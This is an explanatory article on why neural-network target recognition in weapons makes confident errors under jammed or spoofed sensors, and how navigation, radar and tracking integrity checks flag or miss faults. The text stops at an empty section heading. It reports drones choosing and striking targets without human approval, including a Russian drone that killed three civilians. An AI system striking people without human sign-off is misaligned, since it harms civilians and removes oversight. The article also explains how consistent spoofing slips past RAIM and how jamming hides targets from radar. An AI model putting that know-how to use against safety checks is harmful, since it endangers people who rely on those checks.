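# Confident errors of learned perception under jammed or degraded sensor input

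## What is a confident error, and why does it matter in a weapon?

Learned perception is the part of a machine, usually a neural network, that is trained on data to turn sensor input into detections, classes or tracks. It gives each answer a probability, called its confidence, which the rest of the machine often uses to decide whether to act. A confident error is a wrong answer with high enough confidence for the machine to act on it.

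An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program made confident errors when its sensor data changed. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the test in December 2021. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed on 13 December. The program first processed data from a sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then processed data from another sensor that searched for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put its accuracy on the new data at about 25% and its confidence at 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had chosen the training data, himself included, rather than the algorithm.

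The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles in view changed in that test, but nobody jammed the sensor. The case shows that accuracy can collapse while confidence stays high, but not what a jammer would do. The only public account is Simpson's spoken one, which does not cover how many images the testers used, what kind of network they tested or how they measured its confidence. Air Force Times retold the story in 2026 and described the 25% as a score "in real conditions", which is less precise than Simpson's description. The test was part of an experimental program from 2021, so it does not establish an error rate for any system now in service.

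### From sensor to weapon

A weapon that finds its own target works as a chain:

sensor → signal processing → perception → decision logic → weapon action

The sensor (a radar antenna, a satellite-navigation antenna, a camera) converts incoming energy into an electrical signal. Signal processing filters that signal and produces an output such as a range, a position or an image. Perception turns this output into a claim, such as that there is a launcher at a particular bearing. Decision logic compares the claim with conditions that designers and operators have set, such as a permitted area, a target class and a minimum confidence. The weapon then steers, releases, detonates or breaks off.

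Perception is often itself a chain of steps. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design for recognizing targets with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from many echoes along a flight path. Lincoln Laboratory proposed the design in 1993. Pre-screening discards background and keeps regions that may hold a target. Discrimination removes regions where natural clutter has caused a false alarm, and classification names the type of target in each remaining region. An early mistake carries forward because the classifier has to name whatever cropped region it receives, even one that an earlier stage should have discarded.

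A validity flag is a signal from a sensor or tracker that indicates whether the rest of the system may use its output. The flag is added after signal processing, and the decision logic reads it along with the measurement. A satellite-navigation receiver can flag its output as invalid when it loses its satellites, and a radar tracker can do the same when it loses lock.

Learned perception comes after those checks. A camera's status flag typically indicates that a frame arrived complete and on time, so a frame full of fog can still pass. The network then outputs a class and a confidence for that frame. Unless the designers add another check, that confidence is the only value in the chain that the decision logic could use to tell that the network's output may be wrong.

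Electronic warfare is one of the main reasons for putting learned perception into drones, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. When the enemy jams satellite navigation and the control link, software on board can take over. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told the agency that the computer compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand, then adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match. Radio jamming doesn't affect the camera image, but it removes the position fix and cuts off the human operator, either of which might have contradicted the network.

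Weapons of this kind have already been tested and used. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a January 2026 test in which a Swedish drone detected and ranked targets and released a weapon with no human step, though it relied on a human-drawn map. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone to the station and that it selected its target independently on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained the system to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target, so the reported cause is a failure of manoeuvre, and nothing in the account points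 to a confident misclassification. The case does establish that no person approved the network's choice of target before the attack. However, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter for Air Force Times said that it leaves the final strike decision to an operator.

### Jamming, deception and natural degradation

Engineers measure how well a wanted signal stands out by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. They usually give it in decibels:

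$$\text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At 20 dB the signal is a hundred times stronger than the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times stronger.

Jamming is the deliberate transmission of energy that hides the wanted signal in noise or saturates the sensor. In the formula, this energy adds to the denominator. A radar echo with a power of 100 units against 1 unit of natural noise has a ratio of 20 dB. A jammer that puts another 99 units into the receiver lowers the ratio to 0 dB, even though the echo is unchanged. Noise jamming also has a drawback for the side that uses it. *U.S. Navy Electronic Warfare Part 2* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1979) explains that it can highlight the target's presence and direction even while it prevents the enemy radar from measuring the range.

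Deception means deliberately transmitting a false signal that resembles a real one. In satellite navigation it is usually called spoofing. In the Naval Institute's radar example, a ship receives the enemy's pulse and quickly plays back a replica, altered or delayed just enough to give false information. The enemy's receiver then picks up a strong, clean signal, and its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) may look excellent.

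The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) notes that people commonly call almost any active countermeasure "jamming", and suggests "concealment" and "forgery" as more apt names for the two techniques that word covers. The difference matters here because concealment tends to leave a trace in the signal's statistics, while a good forgery is meant to leave none.

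Weather, glare, clutter and faults can worsen sensor data with no adversary involved. "Degraded input" covers all of these causes, hostile or natural.

| Sensor | Jamming | Deception | Natural degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Noise that buries the echo | A delayed replica of the pulse, which shows the target at a false range | Echoes from rain or waves |
| Satellite navigation | A strong transmission that drowns out the satellites | Counterfeit satellite signals that yield a false position | Signals that reach the antenna by way of a building's wall |
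| Camera | A laser that saturates the sensor | A projected image of an object that is not there | Fog, low sun, dirt on the lens |

The SNR scheme is least suited to cameras. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast, but the camera may record the low-contrast scene with very little electrical noise. A check on the camera's signal would then detect no problem, even though a classifier may no longer be able to tell a truck from a launcher in the image.

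As far as Simpson's account goes, his test involved none of this, and the second sensor may have worked perfectly. The program encountered distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Degraded input causes such a shift when the training set lacked examples of the same degradation, but a new vantage point can also cause one, even on a clear day. Zhou and colleagues write that a radar recognition system should cope with unseen imaging conditions, unfamiliar sensors and electronic jamming, though they list jamming separately, under robustness.

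### Scores, probabilities and calibration

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, lightly simplified, with scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ and the confidence $\hat{p}$ are

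$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \hat{p} = \max_k \, p_k$$

Suppose a network has three classes, launcher, truck and empty ground, and gives them scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. The network's output is "launcher" with a confidence of 94%.

Two properties of the softmax formula matter for a weapon. First, the probabilities always add up to one across the classes the network was trained on, so an input that belongs to none of them still gets a full set of probabilities. Second, only the differences between scores affect the result. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 give the same 94% as scores of 5, 2 and 1, although every class has ten points less support. The softmax does not measure whether the input resembles the training data.

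Whether 94% deserves belief is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers a network gives at 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by how many of the $n$ answers fall into each bin $B_m$:

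$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If Simpson's 90% was the program's average confidence, the ECE was at least about 0.65, however the answers were binned, because the formula uses absolute gaps, which cannot cancel out. A calibrated program with that average confidence would get about 10 answers in 100 wrong, whereas this one got about 75 wrong. Simpson's loose wording could also mean that the program rated itself right in nine cases out of ten. In that case the ECE can't be computed, but the mismatch would still be large.

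Even a well-calibrated classifier makes confident errors. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, about ten should be wrong. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) searched for such errors after calibrating all of its classifiers on held-out data, so that poor calibration could not explain the results. Calibration gives a designer a known error rate. A designer who knows that answers above 99% confidence fail one time in a hundred can decide whether that is tolerable for the weapon, and raise the confidence threshold if it is not.

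A network's calibration is known only for the kind of data on which it was measured, because calibration is defined over a particular distribution of inputs and true labels. Guo and colleagues state that their methods for repairing calibration assume training, validation and test data from the same distribution. A changed sensor breaks that assumption, as does jamming if the training data contained none. The network still outputs confidence scores between 0 and 1, but the designer no longer knows what error rates they correspond to.

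### What an abort rule needs

The simplest abort rule for a weapon is "if the input is invalid, do not fire". The rule is logically sound, but it works only if some component flags the invalid input. If the input is corrupt and every flag in the chain reads "valid", the rule does not stop the weapon from firing.

Designers can try to use the network's confidence to flag possible errors. Guo and colleagues suggested something similar for self-driving cars, where the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the detection network cannot confidently predict whether there is an obstruction ahead. In a weapon, the equivalent rule would be "if confidence is below 80%, do not fire". This rule would block a wrong answer given with 55% confidence but not one given with 90% confidence, even if the threshold were raised to 85%.

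It is useful to sort what can come out of the perception stage by its effect on the decision logic:

- **Correct answer.** The decision logic receives a true claim about the scene and acts on it.
- **Flagged failure.** Perception has failed, and a validity flag, an alarm or a low confidence tells the decision logic so. The abort rule has something to act on. (Whether breaking off is then the least harmful course is a separate design problem.)
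- **Silent failure.** The answer is wrong and nothing in the chain marks it as wrong. To the decision logic it is identical to a correct answer.

A confident error that no other check catches is a silent failure. A fail-safe system responds to a detected failure by moving to a state chosen in advance as the least harmful, so it doesn't protect against silent failures. However, a false alarm on a correct answer aborts a sound mission, which gives designers and commanders a reason to set confidence thresholds lower than safety alone would suggest.

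For any one engagement, the chance that the weapon acts on a wrong answer is a product:

$$P(\text{act on a wrong answer}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here "no flag" means every check passes, including the confidence threshold. More accurate perception lowers $P(\text{wrong})$. Abort logic can only lower the other factor, the probability that an error raises no flag, and in Simpson's test any threshold below 90% might have left that probability close to 1.

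Published figures usually cover only accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on Maven, the US military's targeting and intelligence platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct under 30% of the time, so $P(\text{wrong})$ was above 0.7. The article doesn't report how confident Maven was when it was wrong, so those errors could be mostly flagged failures, which an analyst or an abort rule could catch, or mostly silent ones.

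## How do conventional receivers and trackers report that they have lost the signal?

An abort rule depends on some component to flag invalid input, and conventional receivers and trackers usually use a statistical test for this. The designer picks a quantity to monitor, called the test statistic, works out what values it takes when the sensor is healthy, and sets a threshold that those values rarely cross. The chance that healthy data cross the threshold is the false-alarm probability. Five such tests are common in satellite navigation, radar and image tracking.

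### Lock detectors in satellite navigation

A navigation satellite's signal reaches the ground much weaker than the noise in the receiver. To recover it, the receiver generates a copy of the satellite's code, multiplies the incoming samples by the copy and adds up the products. If the copy lines up with the signal, the sum grows large while the noise mostly cancels out. Two feedback loops maintain the alignment. The code loop compares the signal with a slightly early copy and a slightly late one, and adjusts the timing until both match equally well. This timing gives the range to the satellite. The carrier loop follows the phase of the underlying radio wave.

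Both loops can follow noise, so they keep producing numbers after the signal is lost. The receiver therefore runs lock detectors, which test whether each loop is still following a satellite's signal.

The test for the code loop uses carrier-to-noise density, $C/N_0$, which is the power of the carrier divided by the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. Its unit is the decibel-hertz (dB-Hz). If the receiver adds up products for $T$ seconds before it outputs a sum, the SNR of that sum and the carrier-to-noise density are related by

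$$(C/N_0)_{\text{dB-Hz}} = \text{SNR}_{\text{dB}} - 10\log_{10} T$$

Signal and noise arrive mixed together, so the receiver has to estimate how much of each there is. GNSS-SDR's *Tracking*, part of the documentation for an open-source receiver written in software, gives a method that separates them by how much the sums fluctuate. The receiver takes 20 successive sums by default. It averages their squared magnitudes to get $M_2$ and their fourth powers to get $M_4$, and then computes

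$$\hat{C} = \sqrt{2M_2^2 - M_4}, \qquad \hat{N} = M_2 - \hat{C}$$

A steady signal with no noise has constant magnitude, so $M_4 = M_2^2$ and the formula assigns all the power to the signal. The magnitude of pure Gaussian noise fluctuates so much that $M_4$ is on average twice $M_2^2$, and the formula then assigns all the power to noise.

GNSS-SDR smooths its estimate of the carrier-to-noise-density ratio over time and declares the code loop locked if the smoothed value is above a threshold, 25 dB-Hz by default. Under open sky, a GPS signal typically has a ratio of about 45 dB-Hz, which is an SNR of 15 dB for sums of one millisecond. A jammer that raises the noise by 20 dB lowers the ratio to the 25 dB-Hz threshold and the SNR to −5 dB.

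The test for the carrier loop checks the phase. When the loop is aligned, nearly all of the signal falls into one component of the sum, the in-phase component $I$, and almost none into the other, the quadrature component $Q$. Navipedia's *Lock Detectors* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia of satellite navigation, gives a common statistic:

$$\cos 2\phi = \frac{I^2 - Q^2}{I^2 + Q^2}$$

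Here $\phi$ is the phase error. Doubling the angle keeps the navigation data bits, which flip the signal's phase by 180 degrees, from affecting the statistic. The value is close to 1 when lock is good and averages zero if the phase is random. GNSS-SDR's default threshold is 0.7, which corresponds to a phase error of about 23 degrees.

One bad reading could be chance, so GNSS-SDR waits for 50 consecutive failures of the code test, or 5,000 of the carrier test, before it drops a satellite. The receiver may then restart only the loop that failed, or return the whole channel to acquisition, where it searches for the satellite from scratch. If fewer than four satellites remain, the receiver can't compute a full position from them and can flag its output as invalid.

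The two tests depend on each other. Inside GNSS's *Are Carrier-to-Noise Algorithms Equivalent in All Situations?* compares several ways to estimate $C/N_0$ and finds that they perform equally well at medium to low signal strength, as long as the receiver stays in lock. Once the carrier loop slips, the sums no longer fit the estimator's assumptions, so the estimate becomes invalid. $C/N_0$ alone is therefore not a reliable test for loss of lock.

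The choice of thresholds also depends on the mission. According to Navipedia, a receiver built for high accuracy may use strict thresholds, while one built to keep producing positions is likely to use relaxed ones. GNSS-SDR users can change the 25 dB-Hz threshold with a single command-line option. A weapon designer who lowers it will get fewer interruptions under jamming but noisier range measurements.

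### RAIM: checking satellites against each other

A satellite with a faulty clock can broadcast a strong signal that passes both lock tests but gives a wrong range. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for such faults by comparing the ranges with each other. The receiver needs four ranges to compute its position because it must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error. Any additional range should agree with that position, so the receiver can use it as a check.

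The receiver first finds the position that best fits all $n$ ranges. It then takes the residuals, the differences $r_i$ between the measured ranges and the ranges that this position implies. It divides each residual by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the noise expected in that range, and adds up the squares:

$$q^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the noise is Gaussian and nothing is faulty, $q^2$ follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of terms in the sum is called the degrees of freedom. With $m$ unknowns, $q^2$ has $n - m$ degrees of freedom (Joerger and Pervan, 2016, *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*).

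Their simplest example has three measurements of one unknown, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Suppose the readings, in units of the noise's standard deviation, are 10.2, 9.5 and 10.3. The best fit is their mean, 10.0, and the sum of the squared residuals, $q^2$, is 0.38. A fault that adds 6 to the third reading shifts the mean to 12.0 and raises $q^2$ to about 28. The threshold for a false-alarm probability of 0.001 is 13.82, so the fault triggers an alarm, even though the test doesn't use the true value.

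Seven satellites and four unknowns leave three degrees of freedom. For the same false-alarm probability of 0.001, the threshold is 16.27, according to LibreTexts' *A.3*, a table of chi-square critical values. Suppose each range has a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the squared residuals add up to 100 square metres, then $q^2 = 100/25 = 4$, which is close to the healthy average of 3, and the test passes. If they add up to 600 square metres, $q^2$ is 24 and the receiver raises an alarm. With one independent test per second, a false-alarm probability of 0.001 means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Civil aviation uses 1 in 15,000, which would raise the threshold in this example to about 22.

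The test cannot work with four satellites, because the computed position fits four ranges exactly and every residual is zero, whatever the fault. Detecting a fault therefore takes at least five satellites. Removing the faulty satellite takes six, because the receiver has to leave out one range at a time and test whether the others agree, which again takes five. If one of these subsets passes, the receiver can navigate with it. If none does, the mission is interrupted. Joerger and Pervan show that exclusion reduces interruptions but increases the risk of an undetected position error, partly because the receiver can exclude the wrong satellite.

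A position that passes the test can still be wrong. A small fault may stay under the threshold and yet shift the position a long way, if the satellites' geometry gives that range a lot of influence. The receiver therefore computes a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains the calculation, which has three steps:

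1. For each satellite, the receiver calculates how much position error a fault would cause for each unit of the test statistic. It takes the worst satellite and finds the error at the alarm threshold. If all the other ranges were perfect, no single undetected fault could cause a larger error.
2. The other ranges also contain noise, which can partly hide the fault. A fault exactly at the threshold would escape detection half the time. The receiver therefore assumes a larger fault, one that would escape only as often as the permitted missed-detection probability.
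3. It adds a margin for the position error that ordinary noise causes on top of the fault.

The receiver compares this protection level with the alert limit, the largest position error the operation can tolerate. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *SPS RAIM* coverage plots use horizontal alert limits of 185 metres for one class of procedure and 556 metres for a less demanding one. A receiver with a protection level of 300 metres could support the second procedure but not the first, even if it had detected no fault.

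RAIM receivers generally have one message for a suspected position error and another for too few satellites to run the test. Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026) instructs pilots to fly the missed approach if RAIM is unavailable at the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins. The position might be accurate, but the pilot must still break off the approach because the receiver can't check it.

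Jamming can produce this situation in stages. If a jammer makes the receiver lose three of its seven satellites, the receiver still has a position but no longer has RAIM. If it loses one more, it has no full position fix either. A weapon whose decision logic checks only whether a position is available would not detect the first stage.

Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* uses the term missed detection for an excessive position error with a test statistic below the threshold. This is a silent failure, and aviation sets a numerical limit on its probability, called the integrity risk. For a given fault $f$, with position error $\varepsilon$, alert limit $\ell$ and alarm threshold $T$ for $q$, Joerger and Pervan write it as a product, because the position error and the test statistic are statistically independent:

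$$P(|\varepsilon| > \ell,\; q < T \mid f) = P(|\varepsilon| > \ell \mid f) \times P(q < T \mid f)$$

The product closely resembles $P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{wrong})$ for a weapon's perception. However, the designer of a navigation system can calculate both factors, given the assumed noise and a specified fault. Nobody knows in advance how large a fault will be, so the calculation uses the size and direction that make the risk greatest, then weights the result by the prior probability of such a fault. The result is reliable only if the assumptions hold, and classic RAIM assumes that at most one range is faulty at a time.

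### CFAR: a radar threshold that follows the noise

A radar sorts returning energy by arrival time into range cells and tests each cell for an echo. The simplest test compares the power in the cell with a fixed threshold. In the standard model, noise power follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$, so the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold $T$ is $e^{-T/\mu}$. A false-alarm probability of 0.0001 requires a threshold of 9.21 times $\mu$.

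This works until the noise level changes. If a jammer raises $\mu$ by 20 dB, or a hundredfold, the old threshold is only 0.092 times the new average. The false-alarm probability rises to $e^{-0.092}$, about 0.91, so about nine out of ten empty cells appear to contain a target.

Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection avoids this by scaling the threshold to the noise around each cell. The cell-averaging version works as follows:

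1. The detector selects a cell to test and skips its immediate neighbours, called guard cells, because a strong echo could spill into them.
2. It averages the power in $N$ reference cells beyond the guard cells, for example eight on each side.
3. It multiplies this average by a constant $\alpha$ and reports a detection if the tested cell has more power than the result.

The average of a few cells is itself uncertain, so $\alpha$ has to be larger than it would be if the detector knew the noise exactly. Taking this uncertainty into account for independent cells with the same average noise gives

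$$P_{FA} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\right)^{-N}, \qquad \alpha = N\left(P_{FA}^{-1/N} - 1\right)$$

For 16 cells and a false-alarm probability of 0.0001, $\alpha = 16 \times (10^{0.25} - 1)$, or about 12.45. This puts the threshold about 1.3 dB above the ideal 9.21, which makes the radar slightly less sensitive. The false-alarm rate stays constant because the noise level $\mu$ does not appear in either formula.

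If the jammer raises the noise by 20 dB in every cell, the threshold also rises by 20 dB. The radar still produces one false alarm on average in 10,000 empty cells, but a target's echo must be a hundred times stronger to stand out equally well. Echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so the detection range shrinks by a factor of $100^{1/4}$, or about 3.2. A radar that could detect an aircraft at 100 kilometres now detects it at about 32.

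CFAR therefore protects the rest of the system against false targets, but its normal output doesn't reveal that the radar is being jammed. An aircraft at 50 kilometres disappears from the display, and its cell looks the same as an empty one. The detector has, however, measured a background a hundred times stronger than usual. A designer can add a separate test that compares this background with the level of a quiet receiver and sets a jamming flag when it is too high, but the test also has to be connected to the decision logic. Without it, "no target detected" could mean either that the area is clear or that the radar can detect little in it, which would be dangerous in a weapon that checks for civilian aircraft before it fires.

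### Innovation gates and coasting

A tracker links detections over time into a track, an estimate of where one target is and how it is moving. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that alternates between predicting the target's next position and correcting the prediction with a new measurement. The filter also calculates how uncertain each prediction is.

The difference between a measurement and its prediction is called the innovation, $\nu$. Its expected spread, the covariance matrix $S$, combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. The tracker's test statistic is the squared innovation, normalised by this spread:

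$$d^2 = \nu^{\mathsf{T}} S^{-1} \nu$$

If the errors are Gaussian and the model of the target's motion is right, $d^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has dimensions. In two dimensions, 99% of correct measurements have a $d^2$ below 9.21. The tracker uses 9.21 as a gate and ignores any measurement with a larger $d^2$.

Suppose the expected spread is 10 metres from east to west and 20 metres from north to south, with no correlation between the two. A detection 15 metres east and 30 metres north of the prediction has $d^2 = 1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$, so the tracker accepts it. A detection 30 metres east and 40 metres north has $d^2 = 3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, so the tracker rejects it.

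If no detection falls inside the gate, the tracker coasts, which means that it moves the track forward on prediction alone. The uncertainty grows with every step. If a track has a position uncertainty of 10 metres and an independent velocity uncertainty of 5 metres per second along one axis, then after $t$ seconds the position uncertainty is at least

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{10^2 + (5t)^2} \ \text{metres}$$

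This gives about 22 metres after 4 seconds and 51 metres after 10. The filter usually adds an allowance for manoeuvres. The gate widens accordingly, which helps the tracker find the target again but also lets in more false detections.

A single miss is weak evidence that the target is lost. If a radar detects the target in 90% of scans and the tracker's gate captures 99% of those detections, the tracker misses the target in about 11% of scans even when everything works. Five misses in a row would happen by chance only about 1.5 times in 100,000, if the scans are independent. Trackers therefore delete a track after a set number of misses, or once its uncertainty exceeds a limit.

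Coasting is useful when a target passes behind a hill for two seconds. It is risky for a weapon because a coasting track still has a position and a velocity, so it looks like any other track unless the tracker also reports its status or uncertainty. The growing uncertainty estimate is also only as reliable as the motion model, so a vehicle that brakes hard and turns off the road can leave the predicted area well before the filter estimates it could. An abort rule could limit how long a weapon may act on a coasting track, but only if the designers include the time since the last accepted measurement in the tracker's output.

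### Peak-to-sidelobe ratio in image trackers

Some image trackers follow a target without a neural network by correlating each new video frame with a filter that represents the target's appearance. The result is a map with one value for each possible position in the search window. If the target is in view, the map has a sharp peak at its position. Every map has a highest point, even if the target has driven behind a building, so the tracker needs to test whether that point marks the target.

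Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters*, introduced a fast tracker of this type, called MOSSE (Minimum Output Sum of Squared Error), and tested it with the peak-to-sidelobe ratio (PSR):

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{g_{\max} - \mu_{sl}}{\sigma_{sl}}$$

Here $g_{\max}$ is the height of the peak. The sidelobe is the map outside an 11-by-11-pixel window around the peak, and $\mu_{sl}$ and $\sigma_{sl}$ are its mean and standard deviation. The PSR is the number of standard deviations by which the peak exceeds the sidelobe mean.

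In normal tracking, the peak-to-sidelobe ratio (PSR) of MOSSE and two similar filters was typically between 20 and 60. A drop to around 7 indicated that something was blocking the target or that tracking had failed. The tracker can then stop updating its filter, wait, and resume if the target reappears looking much the same.

The pause in updating is essential because MOSSE normally adapts to changes in the target's appearance, giving each new frame a weight of 0.125 and multiplying the weights of all earlier frames by 0.875. If it kept updating while a truck blocked the view, then after 30 frames, or roughly one second of video, the frames from before the truck arrived would have only $0.875^{30}$, or about 2%, of the total weight. The filter would by then represent the truck and its peak could be sharp again, so if the tracker had not already reported the loss, it might never do so.

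The threshold of 7 comes from experience with these filters, not from a probability distribution. Bolme and colleagues found that a peak of 7 was a sign of failure. But if the sidelobe values were independent and Gaussian, such a peak would almost certainly indicate a target, because the chance that any of the roughly 4,000 values in a 64-by-64 window would reach seven standard deviations would be about 5 in a billion. Real images contain edges and textures that partly match the filter, so high peaks occur much more often than in random noise.

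The threshold also doesn't transfer between filters. For a basic filter made by averaging images of the target, the PSR ranged from 3 to 10 and did not predict track quality.

The evidence for the PSR as an alarm is encouraging but limited. Bolme and colleagues ran the filters on seven greyscale videos of faces, toys and vehicles and labelled the results by hand. The PSR was always low when one of the three better filters drifted or failed, which suggests that the alarm would miss few failures under those conditions. But the PSR was sometimes low without a failure. In one video of a face, it dipped during occlusion, fast motion and rotation, although MOSSE tracked the face to the end. The study did not report a false-alarm rate, and none of the videos involved jamming or a laser aimed at the camera.

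### What the tests have in common

Each test relies on an explicit description of healthy data, and most of them have an output that means "no answer".

| Test | Assumption about healthy data | Output that means "no answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Lock detectors | A steady carrier in Gaussian noise | Loss of lock, and no position with fewer than four satellites |
| RAIM | Gaussian range errors of known size | An integrity alarm, or a message that the check is unavailable |
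| CFAR | Exponential noise power with the same average in neighbouring cells | None, unless a separate test flags high background noise |
| Innovation gate | Gaussian errors and a correct model of the target's motion | Coasting status, then a deleted track |
| PSR | A peak far above the rest of the correlation map | A failure flag, while the tracker pauses |

For RAIM, CFAR and the innovation gate, the designer can calculate the threshold from the false-alarm probability alone. This requires no examples of jamming, because the threshold depends only on how the system behaves without it. Thresholds for lock detectors and the PSR depend more on experience, though $C/N_0$ at least has a direct physical meaning.

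An explicit noise model also tends to fail safely when the real noise is stronger than the model assumes. Suppose jamming doubles the standard deviation of every range error in the seven-satellite example, but the receiver still assumes 5 metres. Then $q^2$ is four times as large on average, and it exceeds 16.27 in about one test in four instead of one in a thousand. Similarly, if the innovations in a two-dimensional tracker become twice as large as expected, the gate rejects about 32% of correct measurements instead of 1%. Both systems raise more alarms as their input gets worse, although neither was designed to recognise the cause. This protection covers only errors that make the data noisier or less consistent, so a deceptive signal that does neither can avoid it.

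## When do conventional alarms stay silent?

Conventional equipment also makes confident errors. Its alarms check whether the data fit a description of healthy data, and false data sometimes do.

### False ranges that agree with one another

RAIM compares a receiver's satellite ranges with each other, so it detects errors only when they make the ranges disagree. In the earlier example with three readings of one unknown, a fault that added 6 to a single reading triggered the alarm. Now suppose something adds 6 to all three. The readings change from 10.2, 9.5 and 10.3 to 16.2, 15.5 and 16.3, the best fit moves from 10.0 to 16.0, and every residual stays the same. The best fit is now off by six standard deviations, but the test statistic $q^2$ is still 0.38.

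The same can happen with satellites. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the list of errors in the $n$ ranges, and let $H$ be the matrix that describes how each range changes when the receiver's position or clock changes. For shifts that are small compared with the distance to the satellites, the errors leave no trace in the residuals if

$$\mathbf{e} = H\,\Delta\mathbf{x}$$

for some shift $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ in position and clock. The ranges then describe a receiver that really is at the shifted position, and the best fit lands there. With seven satellites, the errors can vary in seven independent directions. Four of them correspond to shifts in the four unknowns and are invisible to the test. The other three are the test's three degrees of freedom.

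One faulty satellite clock changes only one range, so the ranges will hardly ever agree on a false position. Spoofing can make them agree, because a full set of counterfeit signals describes a single one. The protection level doesn't reveal the spoofing, because the receiver calculates it from the satellites' geometry and the assumed noise. A false position can therefore have the same error bound as a true one. The lock detectors also raise no alarm, since the counterfeit signal is strong and clean.

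### A yacht off course with no alarm

In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe a June 2013 test in which researchers from the University of Texas at Austin broadcast counterfeit civil GPS signals to the antennas of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation. The captain steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned route. The display showed the yacht inside this corridor while it was actually moving out of it. According to UT Austin, the spoofing triggered no alarms on the ship's navigation equipment, whereas jamming would have.

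The researchers also ran their own detector on the logged data afterwards. The detector, an innovation gate, compares the GPS position with one predicted from the ship's compass and speed. In a subtle first stage of the attack, the position error passed 200 metres without an alarm. In an aggressive second stage, the detector caught the attack before the error reached 700 metres in four of five runs. The five runs differed only in when the periodic tests started.

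The detector was expected to miss the subtle stage. Wind and currents constantly push a ship away from its predicted position, so the detector has to tolerate some drift to avoid frequent false alarms. Deception that stays within this tolerance looks like a current. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that the worst-case attack would exceed a 200-metre limit undetected about 90% of the time. In another example, with a limit of 3 kilometres and one false alarm allowed per month, the figure was 67%. The figure fell to nearly zero for limits of 7 kilometres or more, but limits that wide are no use in a harbour approach.

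The result has some limits as evidence about weapons. The ship's speed log was broken, so the detector had to assume a constant speed. The trial also used civil signals, which are unencrypted and publicly documented, while military GPS signals are unpredictable by design and resist this kind of deception. A weapon with a military receiver should therefore be better protected than the yacht was, but a drone with a civil receiver lacks this protection. The same laboratory had already taken control of a civilian drone in flight in June 2012, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports.

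Loss of signal is easier to fix than spoofing, as an older accident shows. In 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* came loose, and its GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed. The crew didn't notice the change, and the ship was 31 kilometres off its track when it ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers then made the loss of GPS more obvious on the bridge, and a second GPS unit became standard. As Bhatti and Humphreys point out, neither change helps against spoofing, because the signal never appears to be lost and both units receive the same false one.

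### False positions and false terrain warnings in aviation

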